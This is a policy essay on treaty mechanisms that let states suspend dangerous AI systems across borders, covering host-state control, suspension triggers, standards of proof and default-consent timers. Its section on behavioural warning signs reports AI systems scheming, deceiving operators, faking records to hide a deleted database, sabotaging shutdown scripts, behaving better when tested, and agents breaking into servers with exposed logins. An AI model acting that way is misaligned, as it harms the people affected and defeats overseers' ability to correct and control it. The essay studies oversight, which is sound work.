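It is unclear whether the promise would hold if the target had nuclear weapons. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are good evidence that states will act, but not that the target will accept it. They include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons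 or had agreed in advance to accept such attacks, and Iran fired missiles in response to the 2025 strikes.

A nuclear power would have particular reasons to break the promise. If its government is secretly building superintelligence, it is already violating the agreement, and there is little reason to expect it to honor the paragraph that protects its attacker. If a company is building it without the government's knowledge, the government might well keep the promise, but the attack would probably have been unnecessary, because a warning would have been enough to make the government stop the company.

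Timing makes this worse, because the acting state may delay its public statement for security reasons. The target could then see missiles approaching, or systems failing in a data center that also serves its armed forces, before it hears any explanation. Its commanders might have only minutes to decide whether this was a measured Protective Action or the start of a war, and they are unlikely to assume the former. The promise is more likely to be kept if C uses a narrow remote halt that it announces at once and can reverse.

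### Pretext, mistakes and escalation

A government could invoke an AI emergency as a pretext for crippling a rival's data centers. Even among close partners, some people FRA interviewed worried that political motives might influence what authorities label as terrorism. Scher and colleagues reply that similar agreements often leave such actions implicit, and that stating the power explicitly lets drafters specify when its use is acceptable, which may help prevent misuse.

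The reply is convincing for actions that governments would have taken anyway, because the clause would require C to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and to face a review. But by shielding C from retaliation, the clause may also encourage some halts that C would otherwise not have risked. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be larger. The clause would also favor powerful states, since few others have the means to disable a data center abroad.

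False attribution is harder to fix by drafting. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the address in C's logs may belong to another victim. If C has to order the operator or go through B, someone who knows the machines has a chance to point out the mistake. When C acts by itself, nobody outside C checks the target before the machines stop, and Article XII does not require anyone to. If a state in Hugging Face's position had struck back on July 13, it would have acted a week before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents.

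Limiting the draft to suspension would reduce the risk of escalation by dropping seizure and military action from the list in paragraph 3. The remote halt would remain, but to disable machines in B within minutes, C would usually need a way into them already. C could get one by breaking into B's data centers in peacetime, but B would treat this as espionage or as preparation for an attack, and the promise in paragraph 8 would not cover it because there would be no emergency yet. B could instead give C access in advance, but few governments would give a foreign state a standing connection to their data centers.

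## The case for leaving the decision with the host state

If B will not give a foreign government a standing connection to its data centers, people in B have to carry out any halt there. On a third view, B should also decide whether to order the halt. C would send B its evidence and request a halt, and B would judge the request under its own law.

This view has a duty version and a voluntary version. In the duty version, a treaty obliges each state to answer other states' requests quickly, to give reasons if it refuses, and to have the legal and technical power to halt AI systems. In the voluntary version, states notify each other of incidents and help if they choose, but no treaty obliges them to halt AI systems or even to have the power to do so.

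### Why B might be the better judge

A halt in the hospital case could take down other services that share the machines, and B is best placed to know which ones. Its officials can ask the data center's owner for a list of customers and check whether an electricity company or an ambulance service is on it. C cannot easily do this from abroad and has less reason to care about the answer. California's legislature had a similar concern in 2024, when it passed S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

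B's courts can also check abuse. If B's government orders the data center to switch off, the owner can challenge the order before judges who have authority over that government. The owner would have no such forum against C or an international council unless the treaty created one. Such a check could work quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, a company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration and would get a decision within five days, and it could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration, so a hospital would not have to wait for the outcome. This argument depends on B's courts being willing to overrule the government, however, and in some states with data centers no judge would do so on a security matter.

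Leaving the decision with the host state also means that fewer parties hold shutdown credentials that could be stolen. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption chip of the 1990s, designed so that the government would hold spare keys. A thief with shutdown credentials could turn off everything the switch controls, and Perez warns that if a system obeys any plausible request, outsiders can take control of it as easily as they can halt it. If a dozen foreign governments held credentials for B's data centers, a security lapse by any one of them could let a thief shut those centers down.

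But CyberScoop criticizes a domestic bill, and its argument counts against any mandatory switch, including one that only B can use. The argument therefore supports the voluntary version more than the duty version.

### Duty or goodwill

The two incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence for the voluntary version. OpenAI did not need a government order to stop its agents, and the victims mainly lacked information.

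Companies may also report more if reporting doesn't lead to compulsory action. After the June order against Anthropic, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if the government responds to that openness with recalls. A company that expects its report to lead to a shutdown has a reason to delay reporting.

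Voluntary cooperation also has some precedent. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who later said the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have quit. Being unable to compel members is tolerable while they all want the worm gone. In the hospital case, the operators have already failed to respond, and at least one of them may prefer to keep its system running.

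The duty version is meant for this situation. B's government can only repeat C's telephone call if it has no power over the data center's owner, however much it wants to help. Once it has that power, C needs only to persuade B. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for B to refuse, because it must put on record what it checked and what it found. C can then send better evidence, or show other governments that B's reasons are poor.

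States have accepted a duty of this kind before. The Budapest Convention requires each party to give its authorities the power to order the quick preservation of computer data, and other parties can ask them to use it. The receiving state may refuse on certain grounds, such as harm to its sovereignty or security. Preserving logs doesn't interrupt anyone's business, though, so those governments gave up less than they would by promising to consider shutdowns.

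Some evidence suggests that missing legal powers matter. Perez had two language models independently classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop would have been possible if a missing element had been in place. That element was the legal authority to carry out or require a stop in 506 incidents, and technology in the other 126.

For autonomous systems, the pattern reversed. The technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases and the authority in only five. Most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, only six were software agents, and the ratings of autonomy were among the least reliable in the study, so the figures are weak evidence about a case like the hospital attack. They do suggest that a treaty should do more than require B to pass a law, because B could end up with a valid order that nobody can carry out.

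### What host states can order today

Few states could meet the duty now. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and corporate policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those, from South Korea, Vietnam and the European Union, cover systems already running. The Chinese rules let regulators halt a service to users, which does not necessarily halt the system behind it.

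| Place | Who can order a halt | On what ground | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, informatization act | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Developers, providers and users |
| South Korea, AI act | The science and technology minister | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The company in breach |
| Vietnam | The responsible state agencies | A serious incident | Developers and providers |
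| China | The relevant regulators, chiefly those for the internet | A provider's refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Providers of AI services |
| European Union | National market surveillance authorities | Breach of the rules, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Providers and other businesses responsible for the system |

Korea's older act comes closest to what C needs. Anyone who receives a shutdown request from an agency must comply unless they have good cause not to, and the legal ground for a request does not obviously exclude patients abroad. But Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to exercising it. C would not know which agency to call. The minister can also only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that receives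 a request might not have one.

Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez considers it the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, the developer or provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a temporary suspension themselves, without waiting to see whether the company acts. For older systems in a grace period, they can ask for a suspension as soon as they find a risk of serious harm. C would want this last power to cover every system, so that it could act before a patient dies.

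China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, usually after warnings and an order to correct the problem. Its rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service. Perez regards the Chinese rules as instruments of information control. The rules may not cover an agent that a company runs for its own purposes and does not offer to the public.

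In the European Union, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. The business using the system must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system, and can give it up to fifteen working days to comply. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These sanctions are strong, but three weeks is too long for C's hospitals to wait. Many of the act's duties also apply only to high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on a system's purpose and may not include a general-purpose agent.

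None of the forty instruments in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. This is a serious gap for a host state such as B, whose best practical control is over the data center. The AI laws mostly address the companies that develop or deploy the system, and in the hospital case that company is in A. B may still have more general powers, such as criminal procedure or a court injunction. Courts ordered 41 of the 241 halts in Perez's collection of incidents.

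Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, suggest measures for China that would fill part of this gap. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and epidemics, and a national standards committee has since issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues mostly discuss prevention, but they also list three measures for the response to an emergency:

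- suspend or restrict access to critically dangerous models, both for the public and inside the company
- suspend or restrict hardware
- call in outside experts, vetted beforehand, to repair vulnerable systems quickly

The researchers also propose that the authorities and the companies that supply computing power watch for signs that an AI system is copying itself. The hardware measure would let the government act at the data center, and the restriction on internal access would cover a case like July's, when the agents were part of a test inside OpenAI. These proposals are not Chinese law, and none of the listed measures deals with a request from another government.

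### The American bills

The United States has already halted an AI system without a law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department based its June order to Anthropic on export controls, which govern foreigners' access to American technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. According to Perez, the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block that method.

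Anthropic got its models back by satisfying the government, which weakens the argument from domestic courts. A host state with independent courts can still halt a system for weeks on grounds it never publishes.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a defined incident, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites that incident, in which the agents used exposed logins to enter at least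 four publicly available services, in support of the bill.

According to the legal site FindLaw, the grounds include ten or more deaths, over $100 million in damage, or a system's attempts to evade a shutdown. For C, much would depend on whether deaths and damage abroad count. Perez points out that the bill covers past harm rather than imminent harm and sets no time limit on a shutdown. It also does not apply to the companies that supply the computing power. Lieu's bill has one cosponsor, and House leaders sent it to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

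Representative Thomas Kean has introduced a kill-switch bill, and the Senate has another, S. 5417. On September 18, Newsom, who had vetoed S.B. 1047 two years earlier, issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch and speed up independent oversight. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill switches as policymakers' proposals, and noted that only some would let officials order their use. California's existing law on frontier models requires developers to report critical incidents but does not let the state interrupt a model.

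A legal power to decide on a suspension may not settle how to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the cruder option of cutting a data center's electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly, even for a moderately dangerous system on known hardware. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup generators might also keep the machines running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centers lost their grid connection. The paper criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to implement the decision. The same criticism applies to a treaty that only requires B to have the legal power.

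### Objections to shutdown powers

Some critics think states should be slow to create these powers. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen in Lawfare, argues that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when a shutdown would be justified. It also cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. A government facing that level of public concern could be quick to use a loosely written power.

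A drafter can specify who decides by naming one authority. Korea's act and the June 2026 American executive order on AI security both show the problem with not doing so. Perez notes that the executive order gives tasks to five officials without putting any of them in charge. Perez also proposes that each shutdown order identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users.

Defining the grounds for a shutdown is harder, because a list precise enough to prevent abuse may leave out the next emergency. Procedural safeguards can make up for some of the risk of vaguer grounds. The Center for Data Innovation, which is generally skeptical of kill switches, asks for written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and a right of appeal, so that the government cannot switch a company off on a verbal claim. In the hospital case, a company's chance to respond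 would have to be very short, or come after the halt.

The June order also suggests the broader reply that refusing to write a shutdown power into law does not prevent shutdowns. It leaves officials to improvise with laws meant for other purposes. However, a clear statute might make them more willing to act.

Frazier's complaint somewhat supports host-state control. A government that has not decided which of its own officials may halt a system, or on what grounds, can hardly let C or an international council halt one. But it can promise to settle those questions at home, which is most of what the duty version requires.

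### When the host cannot or will not act

Today, many host states in B's position would lack the power to halt a system. According to Perez, Australia, Britain, Canada, India and Singapore were among the countries with no binding AI statute in July 2026, and Japan's statute contains no power to halt a system. Hale reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), that Britain's government had since rejected calls for a kill switch. Under the voluntary version, such a host could not compel a shutdown even if it wanted to help. The duty version would fix this, but only if B passes the law and its data centers install the controls before the emergency. A treaty would therefore need a deadline for both, and preferably a joint exercise to show that they work.

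Now suppose that B has the power but says that no such agent is running in the data center, or that the attackers are only routing their traffic through it. B could be right, or it could be repeating what the company told it. Perez finds that almost every AI law relies on evidence from the regulated company and provides little means of testing it. A foreign hospital's logs have no particular standing under these laws.

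The duty to give reasons helps here if B must say what it examined besides the operator's account. A duty to preserve evidence also helps, because it lets someone establish later who was right. But neither duty stops the attack while the two governments disagree, and if B refuses in bad faith, C can only apply diplomatic pressure or act alone.

The hardest case is a system that B's own government runs. B then judges a complaint against itself, its courts may not be allowed to see the evidence, and it may refuse to act citing only "national security". If B has lost control of the system, it probably wants to stop it too and may welcome C's warning. If B is attacking the hospitals on purpose, a suspension clause would not help. Host-state control offers C almost nothing in the cases between these two, where the system is useful to B and the damage falls mainly on C.

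A defender of this view can fairly reply that the alternatives do little better. If B is a great power, no international body can switch off its government's computers against its will, and C could do so only by sabotage or force. This reply is weaker if B is a small state, which might well obey an international order even if it would never have issued that order itself.

### A minimum duty

These cases suggest a treaty provision along the following lines:

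> Each party shall give a designated authority the legal power to suspend an AI system that is causing or about to cause serious harm in another state. Each party shall also ensure that operators under its jurisdiction maintain the technical means to carry out a suspension. The authority shall receive requests at any hour, examine the requesting state's evidence, and promptly either order the narrowest effective suspension or give written reasons for refusing. While it considers a request, it shall require operators to preserve the relevant records.

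The phrase "under its jurisdiction" covers both the company in A and the data center in B, so C can send its request to both governments. Government-run systems are not exempt, though the government would still be judging its own case. The treaty would need to define "serious harm" and "promptly" before any government could sign it.

As written, the provision lets B refuse for any reason it is willing to put in writing. A drafter who wanted a slightly stricter provision could borrow Korea's rule and require B to order the suspension unless it has good cause not to. B would still decide, but it would have to justify a refusal.

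## What should trigger a suspension

The minimum duty applies to a system that is "causing or about to cause serious harm". B and C could argue about those words for days while the hospitals stay offline, so a treaty needs a more precise trigger. Drafters have few existing triggers to copy, because in 2025 Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

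A trigger can be based on a measured quantity, the system's behavior, harm, or the operator's failure to regain control. For any of these, the evidence must be available within hours and should not be easy for the operator or C to manipulate.

### Measured quantities

The operator of B's data center knows immediately how many chips the company rents, so a trigger based on computing power would cause few factual disputes. But like the training limits in MIRI's draft, it would miss an agent that needs only a few chips.

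The number of systems affected is closer to what C cares about. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) uses thresholds of this kind in requiring banks and other financial firms to report serious computer failures. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, and a duration of more than 24 hours. C could not wait a day to see whether its emergency met the duration threshold, and its early count of affected machines might be far too low because intruders often go unnoticed.

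Both sides could manipulate a count. An operator could spread an agent's work over several accounts or data centers so that each stays below the limit, and C could include every machine it took offline as a precaution. DORA makes splitting harder by requiring firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. A suspension clause could copy this rule, though C might need the operator's records to prove that two incidents share a cause.

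### Warning signs in behavior

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose seven indicators that an AI system may be escaping control:

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to follow instructions
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
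- acquiring resources without authorization, such as access rights or data
- competently pursuing the wrong goal, because it happened to match the right one during training
- drifting away from safe behavior after release

The think tank borrowed its method from military intelligence, where an indicator is a sign to watch for and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. It found indications for all seven indicators. In one 2025 case, a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and wrongly told its operator that recovery was impossible.

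Some of these signs are much quicker to observe than others. Unauthorized access shows up in network connections and permission requests, which an operator can check within hours, and C can see part of it from its own side. Resistance to shutdown appears only when someone tries to shut the system down. Scheming could take weeks to establish, because researchers would have to work out what the system is aiming at.

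B's technicians might also examine the agent and see nothing wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognized that they were being tested. If the technicians did see something wrong, the operator could blame a badly worded instruction. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but clearer instructions made sabotage rarer in some models.

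Legitimate software can also set off a trigger based on behavior. Security firms break into systems with the owner's permission, and cloud services start extra copies of a program when demand rises. The clause would have to make suspension depend on whether anyone had authorized the behavior, and the operator is usually the one who knows.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and at Level 5 control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. These levels would make a poor trigger because they mostly describe how AI systems behave in general, and C needs a decision about particular machines. The July incident also fits them badly, since OpenAI's agents were part of a test but broke into another company's servers. The think tank warns that the systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4.

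A few events may be serious enough to act on before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria and tried them on ten incidents. They would escalate immediately if an AI system helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights leaked, or if the developer lost control. But escalation in their scheme means international coordination, which is easier to justify on limited evidence than a shutdown. In a suspension clause, events like these could trigger a duty to report and preserve records.

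### Harm, actual or imminent

C can show within minutes that its hospitals are failing, but needs longer to show that an AI system is responsible. Gomez and colleagues' criteria excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

Existing laws mostly set the level of harm too high or too vaguely for C. California's law on frontier models, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a treaty copied this threshold, C might have to wait until harm on that scale had occurred. The EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to a person's health, which could cover a single patient, but developers have no measure of when harm becomes serious. Both laws usually require that the harm has already happened.

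An emergency clause must also cover imminent harm. California already requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Gomez and colleagues would justify action before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the risk and the damage. The hospital case fits this description well. The company can see what its agent is doing and C can see what is happening to the patients, but neither can see both.

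Imminence is easy to exaggerate. If C predicts a disaster and the halt goes ahead, nobody can later prove that the disaster would not have happened. Operators can benefit when a harm is made up of many small ones. Gomez and colleagues note that each of Grok's sexualized images might count as only moderately severe on its own. The clause should therefore let C count connected harms together.

### An operator that does not stop the system

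*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines loss of control strictly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits the paper's subject, catastrophe, but it would exclude the hospital agent, because someone in B could stop it by disconnecting the right machines.

C can apply a simpler test within hours. C asks the operator to stop the agent by a deadline, say one hour, then checks its own logs to see whether the break-in has continued. C does not have to find out whether the company is unable or unwilling to stop the agent, so a clause should refer to an operator that "has not stopped" the system. Requiring proof of lost control would let off a company that could stop its system but refused.

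The operator might stop one copy and leave another running, or stop the agent and restart it the next day. C might cheat by sending its request to an address it knows nobody reads, which is another reason to require a registered contact point. Sometimes nobody knows who the operator is. In one of Gomez and colleagues' ten incidents, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody identified the operator or the model. A treaty should treat an unidentified operator like one that has failed to act.

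The best trigger for the hospital case combines harm with this test. C would have to show actual or imminent serious harm and provide evidence linking it to particular machines. The operator would then have a short time to stop the system, unless patients were likely to die during the wait. Behavior and numbers would be supporting evidence.

A wider suspension should also require stronger proof. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data center, Class 1 restricts computing or networks more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He requires extremely high confidence for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be catastrophic. Even a full shutdown of B's building would fall in Class 0.

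He also distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like the rules that pause stock trading after a sharp fall. For a hostile system, he recommends deliberate steps, each authorized by officials and kept in place until they verify that the threat is over. This distinction is less useful for deciding when to begin a suspension, because it may be unclear in the first hours which of the two is happening.

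### A fixed trigger for sharing oil

After the 1973 oil crisis, a group of industrial countries signed the 1974 Agreement on an International Energy Program and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. The agreement has a numerical trigger. If the group loses oil supplies equal to 7% of its average consumption, or can reasonably expect to, each member must cut its consumption by 7% and the members must share the available oil. A similar trigger protects a single member that loses more than 7%.

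1. The IEA's staff find that the loss has occurred or is likely, after consulting oil companies, and report this immediately.
2. A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports to the Governing Board within another 48.
3. The Board meets within 48 hours of that report. It then has 48 hours to block the measures, limit them or change their timing.
4. If it does none of these, members must carry out the measures within 15 days.

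This is a reverse vote, so the measures start unless members block them, and blocking them is difficult. Under the 2018 version of the agreement, blocking a group-wide response takes 22 of the 29 voting members, who must also hold 60% of the combined votes, which depend partly on oil consumption. If a single country is short of oil, 26 members must agree to block the measures. The reverse vote applies only if the staff make a finding. If they decline to, the country can still take its case to the Board, but a majority must then vote to start the measures.

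The IEA appears never to have used this trigger. Its *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026. After the supply disruption of 1979–81, the agency created a more flexible system of coordinated measures. It essentially used that approach in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, according to the IEA's history. The US Department of Energy (2013) describes such arrangements as a supplement to the treaty's mechanism.

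The largest test came this year, when the near closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused the biggest oil supply disruption in history, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The IEA announced that its members had agreed unanimously, a day after meeting, to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. Abnett and Hansen (2026) report in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that in October members decided to speed up the release and prioritize diesel, whose price had reached record highs in many markets. The 7% formula counts total oil supplies, so it would not have shown that diesel needed priority.

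Critics had doubted the formula for decades. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* argues that a country losing one supplier bids for oil from others, so the damage may take the form of higher prices without any country recording a 7% shortage. The US Department of Energy explains that prices are not a trigger because they can rise for other reasons. The GAO, the US government's auditor, found data errors that raised serious questions about whether the sharing system would work. Two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) called the threshold arbitrary and loosely measured, and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share.

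A fixed trigger appeals to C mainly because it commits states before they know who will need help. The oil agreement shows that a numerical trigger may miss the emergency that comes, and that governments may prefer to choose their response at the time. An AI treaty would have worse data than the IEA, since nobody publishes regular statistics on misbehaving agents. But the oil agreement also required members to hold emergency reserves, which were useful even though the trigger was not. The equivalent duty for B would be to maintain shutdown controls that work.

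### A discretionary trigger for disease

The International Health Regulations of 2005 rely more on judgment. Annex 2 gives governments four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. It must always report any case of smallpox, SARS and a few other diseases.

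Under Article 12, the WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General must consider the affected country's information, the Annex 2 questions, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic, but the article sets no score that determines the decision. If the affected country still disagrees after 48 hours, the Director-General consults the committee and makes the final decision.

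This allows the WHO to respond to a disease that nobody had thought to list, but it also makes the outcome depend on one person, the Director-General. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members opposed it. The committee was divided over COVID-19 when it first met in January 2020, and he declared an emergency a week later.

Governments probably accept this much discretion because the declaration forces them to do little. The WHO's emergency recommendations are temporary and not binding. B would want narrower criteria for a decision that could close its data center. A drafter could still follow the regulations in using a fixed list for what states must report and a judgment by stated criteria for what happens next.

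### How many alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority receives 1,000 reports of dangerous AI systems, of which five are real. Its test catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.5 real cases and 19.9 of the 995 harmless ones, so only about 18% of its alarms will be real.

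A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, makes it much more likely that a case is real. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 45, which is the 90% detection rate divided by the 2% false-positive rate. The odds start at 5 to 995, then rise to about 0.23 to 1 after one positive result and about 10 to 1 after two.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
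|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by one test | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 4.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Flagged by two tests with shared errors | 4.05 | 10.1 | 29% |

The last row assumes that half of the first test's false alarms come from faulty data that the second test also uses, so the second test repeats them. In the hospital case, C's analysts and an allied intelligence service might both conclude that the agent is in B. If they relied on the same hospital logs, and the attacker had routed its traffic through an innocent customer's machine, both would name the wrong machine. The data center's own record of outgoing connections would be a better second source.

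Requiring two positive results raises the share of real emergencies missed from 10% to 19%. Governments could also undermine the system by filing weak requests. If these requests left only one real report in every 1,000, 67% of the cases flagged by two independent tests would be real, down from 91%.

C's request would probably start with better odds than these, because failing hospital systems already show that something is wrong. The main uncertainty is whether C has found the right machine, so the second source should mainly address that.

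### How much proof, and from whom

Article XII of MIRI's draft uses "credible evidence", the weakest standard a drafter might choose. The phrase can be read to require only evidence that deserves to be taken seriously, even if better evidence points the other way. C could fairly call a single alarm from the example credible evidence, although 82% of such alarms are false.

"Reasonable grounds" requires C to connect its evidence to its conclusion, so that a sensible outsider could reach the same belief. The International Criminal Court must have reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime before it issues an arrest warrant, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A short suspension is more like a warrant than a conviction, because it interrupts someone's activity before anyone has settled the facts.

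A clause that requires only "imminent harm" sets a condition on timing but no standard of proof for C to meet. The word "imminent" can also be read very strictly. In 1841 the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that self-defense requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". If a treaty adopted that meaning, C could lose its case because it telephoned the operator first. The clause should define imminent harm as harm likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could finish.

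A workable standard for halting one agent or one customer's machines would be reasonable grounds, supported by two independent sources, to believe that they are causing serious harm or are about to. If C can get only one source in time, the halt should be shorter. To shut down the whole building, C should have to show that its account is more likely true than not and that no narrower measure would work.

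C should bear the burden of proof at the start, since it is asking for the halt and holds the evidence of harm. But it cannot be expected to prove what happened inside a data center it is not allowed to enter. Once C has shown the harm and traced it to identified machines, the operator should have to produce its records or give another explanation for the traffic. If the operator refuses, whoever decides the case could assume that the records would have supported C.

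International law has a precedent for relying on indirect evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that a state's exclusive control of its territory can keep a victim from obtaining direct proof, so it allowed the victim to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. But the court did not presume Albania responsible merely because the mines were in its waters. Similarly, an attack that passes through a state should not by itself prove that the state's machines are to blame.

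An operator that has lost control of an agent may have no reliable records to produce, because the agent may have altered them. The clause should not count that as a refusal, but C's request should not fail because records are missing. If B's own government runs the system and calls the records secret, B could show them to an expert whom both states accept. If B refuses that too, the inference should go against B.

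## How long to wait before silence counts as consent

Suppose C has met the standard of proof and sent B its evidence, but B does not reply. B's contact point may have nobody on duty, its officials may be arguing about who should decide, or its government may be hoping the problem will go away. A default-consent timer treats B's silence as consent after a set period. B can still make the decision itself by replying before then, and C does not have to wait indefinitely.

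The procedure has five steps.

1. C sends a request that identifies the machines, sets out the evidence and specifies the suspension it wants.
2. B acknowledges the request.
3. The clock starts, either when B receives the request or when it acknowledges it.
4. B orders the suspension, refuses it or says nothing.
5. If B has said nothing when the period ends, the suspension goes ahead as if B had agreed.

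### Clauses for boarding ships

Several treaties already use such a timer for searching ships. On the high seas, a navy normally needs permission to search a foreign merchant ship from its flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A 2005 protocol to the SUA maritime-safety convention sets out how to ask for it. Article 8bis, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), prohibits boarding without the flag state's express permission. But a state can opt to allow searches whenever it has not responded within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm a ship's nationality, or it can give permission in advance.

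The United States has also signed agreements with individual countries for searching ships that may be carrying weapons of mass destruction. *Ship Boarding Agreements*, a State Department overview, describes them as modeled on earlier arrangements against drug smuggling. One of those earlier arrangements is the Bureau of Nonproliferation's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (2002), which the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004) extended to weapons. Panama has two hours to answer a boarding request. Liberia's agreement also treats two hours of silence as consent, according to the Arms Control Association.

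Other agreements set different rules. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) allows four hours for a reply. The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) requires the navy to try again before it treats silence as consent. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) sets a two-hour deadline for confirming a ship's nationality, but a missed deadline does not count as consent.

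| Agreement | When the clock starts | Period | What silence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUA, four-hour option | Acknowledgment | 4 hours | Boarding, search and questioning |
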